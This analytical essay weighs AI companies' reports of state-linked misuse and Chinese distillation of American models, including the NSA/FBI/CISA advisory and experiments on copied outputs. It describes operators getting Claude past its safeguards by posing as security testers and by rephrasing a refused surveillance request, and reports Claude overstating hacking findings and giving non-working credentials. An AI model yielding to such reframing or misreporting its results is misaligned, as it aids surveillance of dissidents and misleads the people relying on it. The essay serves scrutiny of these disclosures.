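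The campaign reached almost nobody. The most-watched YouTube video that OpenAI found had four views. The user's reports described a much larger programme, with 300 operators in one province, and claimed that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. They also described operators posing as American immigration officials to frighten a critic, and the harassment of dissidents' families. OpenAI matched some of these claims to public posts but could not prove or disprove the rest. The admission that over 99% of posts got little response does not look like boasting, though officials writing to their superiors have an obvious reason to inflate their results.

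The headline of Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) is accurate about the plan against Takaichi, but ChatGPT did help the same user edit reports on influence operations. The campaign went ahead despite the refusal, and OpenAI found out only because the user kept coming back to ChatGPT.

### Anthropic's espionage and police cases

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators had got Claude to comply by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had overstated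 its findings and sometimes reported login details that did not work.

Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, so others could not check its account against their own records. They also objected that Anthropic had not explained why it blamed the Chinese state. Some doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed, because it used common hacking tools. The Chinese government routinely denies sponsoring hacking and says its accusers lack evidence.

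Anthropic's later findings do more to resolve doubts about the 2025 attack's autonomy than about its attribution. In September 2026 Anthropic described similarly automated attacks by criminals, a lone activist and a Russian-speaking espionage operator, this time with indicators for many of the cases. If a lone activist can run such an attack, the 2025 account is easier to believe, but an attack's quality is weaker evidence of a government's involvement. Anthropic itself now writes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible.

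In one of the Chinese cases from September 2026, Anthropic banned accounts it linked to "municipal public and state security organs", which used Claude for "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code to query a government database and prepare daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A person at a police academy obtained guidance that named ten private citizens to "control", for example by stopping them from petitioning the authorities or watching their movements. A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, asked it for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and turned the bureau's method into a manual for colleagues.

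Claude at first refused one of the requests that led to the guidance on the ten citizens, but complied when the user rephrased it. In another of the three operations, it complied over many sessions without objecting. Anthropic's account is more credible because it discloses these failures, which a company writing only to embarrass Beijing would have little reason to include.

A government database and an office's internal templates are also rare clues that can support an attribution to the state, but readers have to trust Anthropic's description of them. Anthropic gives no overall confidence level for this case, although it does for two other Chinese surveillance operations. It also calls the person at the academy a student in one passage and a "police academic" in another. The difference matters because a student may have been doing coursework, while an academic may advise serving officers.

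### Who counts as state-linked?

The state security bureau is the simplest case, since it is part of the government and used Claude for its official work. A contractor's link to the state is less clear. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking user who tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies, but refused requests for covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas. The same user drafted bids to sell surveillance systems to Chinese government offices. Anthropic concluded, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for state security rather than an officer.

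The label is even weaker for a group in Changsha, in southern China. Anthropic calls the group's activity espionage and says the group collected material of interest to state intelligence. But two of the operators were undergraduates, and Anthropic does not name any agency directing them. It also says the group limited its hands-on break-ins to victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign espionage operation. The operators may have been working for the state, hoping to be hired by it, or building a reputation.

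Anthropic's report includes several scientists on state grants whose countries it withholds. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. One, on a state-supported programme, used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules in the search for painkillers and other medicines. The catalogue could also help someone design a paralysing agent. Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional restrictions. Governments pay for university research in most countries, so a grant alone is weak evidence of what a scientist intends.

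Bans serve different purposes depending on the user. When Anthropic bans a police bureau, it stops helping with the surveillance of dissidents, which is a good enough reason even if the bureau can switch to another model. The bureau probably can, since the law-enforcement user in OpenAI's case reported that teams in their province had tried the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Banning a contractor may disrupt work for several government clients at once, but those clients can hire someone else.

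The safety case for banning a scientist depends on the project. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning a researcher who is trying to adapt bird flu to mammals might help prevent a pandemic, but banning a soil chemist only enforces the regional policy. The bird flu work would be about as dangerous if a private foundation funded it. Anthropic proposes verifying users and institutions before giving them access to the most capable biology tools, which at least takes account of the differences in risk between projects.

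Every ban also deprives the developer of information. Anthropic observes that researchers inadvertently reveal secrets to Claude that help defenders understand emerging threats. Once it closes an account, it stops getting this information from the user unless they return and it recognises them.

### Is the naming selective?

OpenAI and Anthropic also publicise misuse from countries other than China. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report probably came from China, as did two of the seven in its February 2026 report. None of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report is Chinese. The actors behind them include Russian state media, Iranian propaganda offices and a French advertising agency, and Anthropic attributes one operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner. The report's six weapons cases involve three Chinese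 actors, two Russian and one Yemeni.

Neither Anthropic's September 2026 report nor OpenAI's February 2026 report includes a case against an American government agency, though both companies have supplied such agencies. Perhaps no agency broke the rules, or perhaps their contracts allow things that the public terms forbid. Because the companies choose which cases to publish, the absence of such cases can't show whether they treat American agencies more leniently.

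The companies also choose how much attention each case gets. In June 2026 OpenAI devoted a whole report to two Chinese campaigns that it placed in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. One campaign criticised data centres, and OpenAI linked the other to false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. Four months earlier, OpenAI had given only one of a report's several chapters to a probably Russian operation, which it placed in the higher Category 4 because the operation got articles into African news sites.

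OpenAI said it published the June report because of what the campaigns revealed about Chinese intentions, and it called the American debate over AI and technology policy legitimate. But OpenAI has a stake in that debate because it needs the data centres. That stake gives readers more reason to doubt its judgement about what deserves a separate report than to doubt that the accounts existed.

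## What copying are Chinese developers accused of, and how good is the evidence?

To support an accusation of copying, a developer has to connect the accounts that collected its model's replies to a particular laboratory, and then connect those replies to a model the laboratory trained. OpenAI, Anthropic and three American security agencies have between them accused eight Chinese companies, and the evidence for each connection varies a lot by case.

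### OpenAI and DeepSeek

The dispute began with R1, a model that the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 works through a problem step by step before it answers, as OpenAI's most advanced models did, and DeepSeek seemed to have built it very cheaply. Bloomberg reported that month that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people possibly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. After R1 came out, OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to a later Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times (2026). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of distillation.

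People in Washington soon treated the suspicion as fact. According to FDD's think-tank brief *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT. Claiming this goes further than investigating whether it happened. Mahmood, who has written on AI policy for the America First Policy Institute, told the House Select Committee on China in written testimony that DeepSeek carried out a distillation attack "in early 2025" to create R1. But R1 was out by 20 January, so any copying used to make it must have happened mostly in 2024.

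In a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work while preparing its next model. An internal review suggested that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached American models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that employees had written code to collect replies automatically and that it had found networks of unauthorised resellers. It linked distillation on its platform mostly to China and occasionally to Russia.

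These observations are suspicious, but they also fit other explanations. DeepSeek's staff can't openly use OpenAI's models from mainland China for any purpose, so hiding their location doesn't show what they wanted the models for. AI developers also routinely use scripts to run the same test questions through rivals' models and compare scores. The number and content of the requests would help distinguish testing from copying, but Bloomberg's account of the memo includes neither a count of exchanges nor sample prompts. The memo refers to "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees", according to a Reuters report quoted by The News International. That wording leaves open how OpenAI linked the accounts to the employees and whether DeepSeek had told them to do it.

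OpenAI declined to comment on its memo, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

### DeepSeek's account of R1

DeepSeek had already responded to the suspicion about R1 in September 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described the model's training in the journal Nature. The researchers started from V3-Base, a model that DeepSeek had trained to predict text. They gave it problems with known answers and rewarded it for correct final answers, regardless of its reasoning. At this stage the model had no worked examples to imitate. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

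The researchers called this experimental model R1-Zero. To make R1, they went back to V3-Base, trained it on thousands of worked examples, then added further rounds of training with rewards and examples. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition. If the account is accurate, DeepSeek could have reached nearly all of R1's mathematical ability without anyone else's reasoning traces. The later stages improved R1 far more in other respects than in mathematics, such as how well people would like its answers to everyday questions, so the mathematics result does not rule out that copying contributed to R1's other abilities.

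When the paper's referees asked about OpenAI, DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. But according to a passage from the paper's supplement, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, some of the web pages used to train the base model, V3-Base, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly, although DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not intentionally include such text in the last phase of that training.

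The admission matters for R1 because rewarding right answers only works on a model that already produces some. V3-Base was better at reasoning problems than OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, and OpenAI's text on the web may be part of the reason. OpenAI's complaint is that people collect replies through its service against its terms. Picking up such text from public pages is a different practice, but it can leave similar traces in a finished model. If a Chinese model introduces itself as ChatGPT, it may have learned to do so from API replies or from a public web page.

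DeepSeek's denial is also narrow, covering only R1 and OpenAI's reasoning examples. It doesn't address Claude or any model that DeepSeek trained later. Outsiders can't verify the denial because DeepSeek released the model's weights and samples of its data, but not the full training set. Stanford's researchers gave the company no credit for disclosing how it acquired data, partly because it had not fully explained what it used between V3 and R1. Nature's referees could question DeepSeek's researchers, but they didn't have the training set and so couldn't search it.

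OpenAI has reported suspicious access, and DeepSeek has described a credible way of building R1 without it. Only DeepSeek has the training data, which would probably show whether it copied from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic has published much more than OpenAI. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these exchanges. DeepSeek, which Anthropic listed first and which is by far the best known of the three, accounted for only about 150,000, or 1% of the total.

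Anthropic attributed each campaign to a specific laboratory with high confidence. It relied on IP addresses, metadata (the technical details that accompany a request), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, what unnamed "industry partners" had seen on their own platforms. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such matches are rare and, if Anthropic has described them correctly, can support an attribution.

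The content of DeepSeek's requests is also evidence of their purpose. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, and a developer can use such grades directly as training rewards. In others, it asked Claude to write inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic inferred that DeepSeek wanted to train its models to steer conversations away from those subjects, and thousands of such rewrites have few other obvious uses.

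Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic regards this as a rare view of distillation from start to finish. The campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That switch alone is weaker evidence of distillation than it seems, because any heavy user with automated software might move to a better model the next day.

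In a June 2026 letter to the US Senate, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models, of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The account figure comes from an AI-generated digest of reporting by the Chinese outlet Caixin Global (2026).

The September threat report described further campaigns by seven laboratories: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai), the phone maker Xiaomi and the image-recognition company SenseTime. Anthropic again claimed high confidence. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, each account averaged about 860 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, so software must have sent nearly all of them.

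Some of the September evidence directly concerns training, which is usually the missing link. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, while Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected and to score training data. Such use lets Anthropic see part of a company's training process, because the code and data pass through Claude. Outsiders can't read those exchanges, but they would be far stronger evidence than a large number of requests.

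The September case against MiniMax rests on a weaker inference. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax built the service to collect customers' exchanges for training. But a reseller interested only in profit would probably offer the same models, since its customers can get Chinese ones without help. Anthropic also does not explain how it connected MiniMax to the shell company, which Anthropic itself describes as having no obvious links to MiniMax.

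### What the numbers measure

Most of the published counts come from Anthropic. The last column of the table gives the daily average for each count, treating May to July as 92 days.

| Accusation | Company | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Not stated | – |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Not stated | – |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | Not stated | – |
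| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | – | – |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | about 1.6 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | about 250,000 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | about 860,000 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | about 200,000 |
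| September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | about 20,000 |
| September 2026 | SenseTime, MiniMax | No count | – | – |

The totals give a misleading ranking. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but Anthropic counted Moonshot's exchanges over three months and DeepSeek's over two weeks. DeepSeek sent more than three times as many exchanges per day, a pace that would have produced about 80 million in three months. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether DeepSeek kept that up, and the two weeks may have been unusually busy.

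Adding up the column may count some exchanges twice. Anthropic's June letter and its September report both concern Alibaba, and the period the report covers includes the weeks just before the letter. Alibaba's total for the two is between 151 million exchanges, if the September count includes everything in the letter, and about 180 million, if they don't overlap at all.

Zhipu's figures overlap in a different way. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Zhipu over 17 days, and over 3 million in ten days in June. In the same ten days, it counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through Zhipu's process for cleaning up reasoning traces. The smaller figures are apparently parts of the larger ones, so adding all three would give 7.2 million, more than double the 17-day total. Account numbers also overlap, because some accounts in Alibaba's pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too.

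A single training example can also take several exchanges, as it could for Zhipu, which used most of its exchanges to tidy material it already had. Programming tasks take even more. If a model needed 100 exchanges (an invented figure) to fix a bug, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges would amount to 121,000 finished tasks.

Anthropic's count of requests it attributed to DeepSeek rose about eightyfold between February and September, from 150,000 over an unknown period to 12.1 million in two weeks. DeepSeek may have expanded its copying that much, but Anthropic had also improved its detection, and the later count seems to include requests from DeepSeek's customers, which the February report did not mention.

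The number of requests can help test one innocent explanation, that Chinese engineers were simply using Claude to write code. That would still break Anthropic's regional policy, but it would not be distillation. DeepSeek's Nature paper lists just under 200 authors. Even if the company had 1,000 employees by July 2026, each would have had to send 860 requests a day, which is a lot even with automated programming tools. Alibaba has more than 100,000 employees, so its 1.6 million requests a day come to no more than 16 each. That volume proves very little, so the accusation against Alibaba depends on what the requests contained. Anthropic says that they followed a fixed pattern designed to collect Claude's reasoning, and that Alibaba converted the results into training data.

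### Customers' conversations

The September report also alleges that some laboratories passed their customers' conversations to Claude. A customer who typed a question into Moonshot's Kimi would get Claude's answer, with nothing to indicate its source. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It alleges that DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who were using third-party programming tools. Xiaomi, by contrast, answered its customers with its own model, saved the conversations and sent them to Claude afterwards.

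A developer would have good reason to send its customers' requests to Claude. Invented prompts tend to be tidier than real ones, and a company that wants its model to handle real work needs examples of real requests. Sending those requests to Claude gives the developer a strong answer to go with each one. In Moonshot's and DeepSeek's case, the customer would also get the better answer.

The Chinese developers' customers probably did not know that their data was reaching Anthropic in San Francisco. According to Anthropic, one Kimi user, whom it believes to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Engineers working on a police case-management system sent their work to DeepSeek. Someone handling data from a Russian government agency tied to the defence ministry also sent DeepSeek material that included live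 login details for a database. Other conversations, in at least a dozen languages, contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, many of whom had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe.

If this is right, it damages the laboratories more with their own customers and government than a charge of copying an American rival would. That gives Anthropic a motive to publicise it, but a false claim would be risky because many people could contradict it. The companies whose documents leaked could compare dates with their own records, and the routing services could check what they had sent and to whom.

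Anthropic has not publicly ruled out that an intermediary, rather than Moonshot, substituted Claude for the model the customer had chosen. Dishonest resellers normally supply a cheap model in place of an expensive one, so they would have little reason to replace Kimi with Claude unless stolen credentials made Claude cheap. Anthropic reports that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. This suggests that Moonshot made the substitution, provided that Anthropic observed the extraction rather than inferred it.

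Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers, and nothing in Anthropic's account of the case suggests that it asked Moonshot.

### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on what the NSA called "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI companies. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, but not Xiaomi or SenseTime. Anthropic's reports do not mention StepFun. The agencies alleged that the six companies they named had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

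The advisory links each company to particular models and periods. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists Moonshot's campaign from mid-2025, Alibaba's in late 2025, StepFun's in late 2025 and early 2026, and Z.ai's by mid-2026. Some of the advisory's information must come from sources other than Anthropic's public reports, which don't mention StepFun's accounts or the copying of Grok. The agencies may have used other companies' records, their own intelligence, or both.

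Other parts of the advisory seem to repeat companies' findings. The agencies cited MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had published in February, and relied on industry disclosures for the size of the proxy networks. The agencies may have checked these findings first, but readers can't tell, so they can't treat the advisory as independent confirmation of the February report on MiniMax.

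U.S. agencies alleged that DeepSeek's distillation campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They listed the targets as Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, previews of Gemini 2.5, several variants of GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, when only some of the GPT-4 variants on the list existed. The agencies may mean the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later, in which case most of the list is not evidence about how the original versions were trained.

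That undercuts the agencies' best-known claim, that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from "extensive malicious distillation". The figure is for the original V3. DeepSeek's technical report presented it as the cost of the final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments, so anyone who quoted it as the full cost of the model had already misread it. As SecureWorld points out, the agencies based their criticism on DeepSeek's report and offered no independent estimate.

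The advisory and Anthropic's September report also differ on Moonshot. The agencies alleged that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic wrote that the customer requests Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Opus, a less advanced line. It acknowledged only one distillation case involving its most advanced class of models, apparently Zhipu's abandoned attempt on Fable. The agencies may have information that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish.

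The agencies' figures are also oddly low beside Anthropic's, which suggests that the agencies weren't just adding up the companies' latest numbers. If an average exchange contains 1,000 tokens, which is modest for programming work, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges alone come to about 151 billion tokens. The agencies' "billions" could cover that, and they may have finished their count before the summer.

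The advisory's boldest conclusion is that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development (quoted in Lyngaas, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*). The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies badly wanted the outputs, but it doesn't measure how much their models gained from them. Toner, who thinks the evidence of copying is strong, told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

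The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not claim that the government ordered or helped them. This is a much smaller charge than many headlines implied by saying "China". SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed the campaigns. Awareness is plausible, because six large companies could hardly hide such an effort from a government that watches them closely.

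### Corroboration and checking

Several American developers have reported the same kind of activity. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries, and Mahmood lists xAI, which makes Grok, among the accusers. The White House made the accusation in general terms in an April 2026 memo, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Each developer has its own records, so it is very unlikely that they are all mistaken about the practice. This is the main reason to accept that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale.

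Agreement between developers is less helpful for establishing who was responsible, because developers share technical indicators and can pass on a wrong label. For example, Anthropic might decide that a proxy network works for DeepSeek and tell OpenAI, which then finds the same network in its records and reports that it has seen DeepSeek too. If the network actually serves a dozen clients, both companies would be wrong, but their reports would seem to confirm each other. Evidence tied to named people at a laboratory avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who else uses the network. A case in which two developers identified the same laboratory separately before comparing notes would also avoid it, but Anthropic has not published such a case in enough detail to check.

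Outsiders' judgements mostly depend on the companies' own disclosures. Toner cited the February disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic when she called the evidence strong. She knows the industry well and had no obligation to defend the companies, but she was assessing their reports rather than their records. A court seems unlikely to examine those records soon. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that the American companies had chosen lobbying over civil suits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

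Anthropic could let outsiders check more of its case. Its September report included indicators, such as domain names, for a network of deceptive dating apps, but none in the chapter on distillation. Anthropic may want to avoid showing the laboratories which of their traces it can detect, and a list of addresses from a commercial proxy network might incriminate innocent customers. Even so, it could let an independent auditor read a sample of the exchanges on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. Toner recommends this arrangement for sensitive safety information, and it would work just as well for attribution. An auditor could at least confirm that the metadata identifies the researchers Anthropic says it does.

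The laboratories could also publish evidence of their own. DeepSeek could let an auditor search R1's training data, and Moonshot could show where it sent customers' requests during the ten days in question. Neither disclosure would be easy, since training data is among a developer's most valuable secrets. But denials alone will convince few people while both sides keep their records private.

The companies have mostly said nothing so far, and none of the six named in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web, though the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegations. The companies' silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to keep quiet whether or not the allegations are true.

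It is unclear whether the accusers gave any of the laboratories a chance to reply before publication. Fox News obtained Anthropic's February findings before they were published, but neither that report nor the September chapter on distillation mentions contact with the laboratories or includes a response from them. Security companies often name hackers without contacting them first, because a warning would give them time to hide evidence. That reason applies while a campaign is running, as MiniMax's was when Anthropic found it, but it is weaker once the developer has closed the accounts and is about to publish. Unlike anonymous hackers, Moonshot and Alibaba also have press offices and lawyers, and a week's notice would have let them point out a mistaken date or a misidentified employee.

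## How much does copying help, and does it remove safeguards?

Even if every alleged campaign took place, it is unclear how much the copied outputs improved the Chinese models, or whether copying explains any weakness in those models' safeguards. The safety case for exclusion depends on both points. Cutting off the outputs won't slow Chinese developers much if the outputs made little difference, and it won't fix safeguards that are weak for other reasons.

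### How dependent are Chinese developers?

The NSA, CISA and FBI, which called distillation the "core" of the six companies' development, also claim that it makes that development significantly faster and cheaper. The executive summary of their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), gives no figures for the time or money saved.

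Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, had reached a different view in the February Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He considered the gains real but "very jagged". A developer without its own training process for a skill can improve quickly by copying the model that is best at it. But he doubted that copying was crucial to the Chinese laboratories' post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model.

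Anthropic has since attributed 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks to DeepSeek, so that last judgement is out of date. Lambert's general reasons hold up better. Copied text is hard to use, and researchers have seen many cases where a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse. The best models also now depend on reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A model trained this way learns from its own attempts at a problem, and another model's attempts can't replace these. But an outside model can write the problems and grade the attempts, and Anthropic alleges that Zhipu used Claude for both. Reinforcement learning therefore leaves more room for outside help than Lambert suggests.

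Lambert also explains that Chinese developers might copy heavily without depending on copying. They lack the chips to generate enough training text with their own models, and buying replies from an American model is an easy way to get more computing power. If so, the scale of the campaigns may reflect a shortage of chips more than of ideas, which weakens the agencies' inference that copying on this scale is "core". Toner likewise considered several other factors at least as important as distillation. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improved a model.

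### From exchanges to training data

Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot in February contained about 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's dataset for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates worked examples, had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought a dataset ten times that size would be reasonable.

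The table applies his assumptions to the larger allegations and adds a low estimate of 1,000 tokens per exchange. The last three columns are in billions of tokens.

| Company and report | Exchanges | At 1,000 each | At 10,000 each | At 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 13 | 130 | 325 |
| Zhipu, September | 3.4 million | 3.4 | 34 | 85 |
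| DeepSeek, September | 12.1 million | 12 | 121 | 303 |
| Moonshot, September | 23 million | 23 | 230 | 575 |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 151 | 1,510 | 3,775 |

The low estimate may be the most realistic for programming, because programming tools usually resend the whole conversation with each request. Suppose a task takes 100 exchanges and each adds 500 new tokens. The average request contains about 25,000 tokens, and the 100 requests total about 2.5 million. But the finished conversation, which is what a developer would train on, has only 50,000. The higher estimates make more sense for single replies with long reasoning traces. A developer would also discard many replies as wrong or repetitive.

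Even on the low estimate, Alibaba collected 7.5 times as much text as Olmo 3's dataset contains, so it could have discarded six in seven replies and still had a dataset of that size. DeepSeek's February total is less than a fifth the size of Olmo 3's dataset, even on the high estimate. If Anthropic's count is right, Alibaba had enough material to affect its post-training substantially.

### Measured gains

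Researchers can measure how much copying improves a model by training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and testing the student. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports one of the larger gains. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on outputs from Claude 4 Opus. On the tested tasks, the trained Llama model nearly matched and sometimes beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models less than a year earlier. Within a family of teachers, each new release produced a larger gain. But the training only worked well when it covered a subject close to the one tested.

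That last finding appears to conflict with Anthropic's claim in September that distillation can spread dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic cites its own research but gives no figures. The two findings could both be true if reasoning traces improve a model's general problem-solving but the model gains specialist knowledge only from specialist data. Readers can't check this unless Anthropic publishes its results.

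*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for programming. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A student that had only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, solving 43 fewer problems. The full traces are therefore valuable, which helps explain why the laboratories allegedly went to such trouble to get them. The article does not give the student's score before training, so the total benefit of copying may or may not be much larger than those 43 problems.

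Other experiments found small gains or losses. In *Caliber* (2026), three small Qwen2.5 models were trained on a teacher model's answers to 12,042 questions. The smallest gained 7.0 percentage points on new questions, and the other two gained 3.1 and 3.6. The training also used the teacher's scores for the possible answers, which Claude customers don't get. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a small Qwen model lost 22.6 points on reasoning after training on safety examples from a DeepSeek model of similar size.

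These results fit Lambert's "jagged" gains better than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. But they can't rule out that claim, because most of the student models were small and the Chinese laboratories have far more data and staff to make copying work. New defences against distillation may provide a better test. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that they had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If Chinese models keep improving at the same pace without switching to distilling another American model, it will be hard to argue that they depended on Claude.

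### What Kimi's weakness at hacking suggests

In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In one, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, whereas the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The other was a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5.

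The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying may explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset built from Claude's replies would contain few good examples of hacking. A model trained on it could do well on ordinary programming and still be poor at hacking.

If so, Moonshot relied heavily on Claude, and Claude's filters limited what it could copy. Anthropic's account of Zhipu partly supports this. Zhipu's researchers reportedly stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills because its safeguards got in the way, and turned to Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

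But Kimi K3 may be a weaker model. Chinese models have trailed American ones on cyber tests since at least early 2025, and the institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Moonshot might also have put less effort into hacking skills than into skills its customers pay for. The test result doesn't show which explanation is right. Filters also would not stop all copying of dangerous skills. In the Llama experiment, the teacher's outputs had passed its safeguards and still improved the student's harmful capabilities.

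If the agencies are right about dependence, excluding Chinese developers effectively could put them well behind and delay the dangers of their models. If Lambert is right, they will stay fairly close to the frontier regardless. The Decoder cites an earlier AISI estimate that the best open models were four to seven months behind. With a gap that short, Chinese developers would encounter a new danger soon after American ones, and a warning from an American company could still be useful.

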